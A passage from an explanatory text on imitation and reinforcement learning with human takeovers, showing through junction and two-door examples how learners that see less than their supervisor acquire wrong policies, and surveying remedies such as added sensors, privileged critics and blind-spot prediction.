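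With RLIF, driving on at the junction receives a reward of −1 in 5 per cent of cases, or −0.05 on average, while waiting receives 0. Unless the supervisor also objects to waiting, the car learns to wait at the junction forever. A task reward for making progress can outweigh the penalty, but then the car drives on even when there is a cyclist, because it can't distinguish the two situations.

HG-DAgger also makes the hazard seem more common than it is, because it adds only the human's corrections to the training data. Suppose the human brakes in 5 of the 100 approaches to the junction in the original recordings, and the supervisor then takes over in 50 of the next 1,000. If each takeover adds one example, 55 of 150 examples now show braking. The policy brakes on about 37 per cent of approaches, more than seven times as often as necessary, but still drives on in 63 per cent of the cases with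 a cyclist.

When the human prevents every mistake, the agent may instead become overconfident. Suppose that in the two-door example, whenever the agent reaches for the wrong door, a supervisor steps in and opens the right one. Every opening in the buffer, including the human's, has a reward of 10. The critic learns that opening a door is better than taking the penalty for looking, so the agent never looks. It averages 10 while the supervisor is present and −45 once the supervisor leaves. Recording the human's action instead of the agent's doesn't prevent this, because neither door produces a bad result in the data.

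A penalty for takeovers can change this. If each takeover subtracts $c$ from the reward, opening a door at random is worth $10 - c/2$, so the agent prefers to look once $c$ exceeds 2. The agent then has a reason to find out what the supervisor already knows. But this works only if the supervisor lets the agent look. The participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress, and a robot that pauses to look may appear to be stuck. A supervisor who can already see the answer could therefore take over while the robot is looking, and so discourage it from looking.

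The supervisor in this example has to step in half the time, no matter how long the agent trains without looking. If takeovers stay frequent in one kind of situation and the human can give a good reason for them, the designer should consider whether the agent's input is missing a variable.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict where agents trained in a simulator will make mistakes in the real world because their state leaves out a relevant feature. A blind spot is a situation where the agent makes such mistakes and cannot anticipate them. The method learns where the blind spots are from the demonstrations or corrections of an oracle that knows the right action.

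The feedback is noisy because the same observation can be safe on one occasion and dangerous on another. In the junction example, 95 per cent of approaches need no correction, so a majority vote would label the junction safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the conflicting labels statistically, allow for the rarity of blind spots, and train a model to predict them in states without feedback. In two test domains, the model predicted blind spots better than the baselines did, and the agent could use its predictions to decide when to ask the oracle for help. The agent still can't tell whether there is a cyclist, but it can learn to ask for help at the junction.

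### Restoring the missing information

Adding a sensor is the most direct remedy if the designer knows what is missing. A camera that covers the side road makes the cyclist visible to the learner, so takeovers at the junction become useful examples. Data collected before the change may be of little use because they don't show which approaches involved a cyclist.

Memory can help with the loaded van, but not with a cyclist who never appeared on camera. It also gives a clone more chances to copy its own past actions, though training on the agent's own runs reduces this risk.

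If the agent can get the information by acting, it needs an incentive to do so and enough freedom to try. Human demonstrators could look through the window even when they already know which door is right, so that their demonstrations include looking. A clone could then learn both to look and to choose the right door, and a BC term would no longer penalise looking.

A designer can also give the critic the full state during training, because only the actor has to rely on the robot's own sensors afterwards. In the two-door example, such a critic assigns 10 to the right door and −100 to the wrong one, instead of treating any door a human opened as good. Opening a particular door without looking then averages −45, so looking first is better. The critic also needs the agent's past observations as input, since otherwise it can't distinguish an agent that has looked from one that hasn't. This approach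 still requires some data on wrong choices, and it is easiest in a simulator, where the full state is available and mistakes do no real damage.

If none of this is possible, the human may have to remain involved. Bareinboim and colleagues note that a person's intended action can contain information about something the agent can't observe. They consider systems that can consult the human only part of the time, such as a car that may ask its driver for input during no more than 10 per cent of a journey. In their simulation, a 10 per cent limit improved performance only slightly over full autonomy, while a 90 per cent limit came close to the performance with constant human input. They conclude that human intuition can remain valuable even after the agent has finished learning.

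Direct evidence on human takeovers is scarce for cases where the learner sees less than the human. The teachers in the ADVISOR, COSIL and TGRL experiments were trained policies or programs, and COSIL and TGRL need the teacher's action in every state the learner visits, which a human who only occasionally takes over can't supply. The studies of human takeover in earlier sections compared algorithms, input devices or styles of intervention, but not how much the supervisor could see. A direct test would have the same people supervise the same robot twice, once watching it in the room and once with only its camera images, and then measure how well the robot performs without them.
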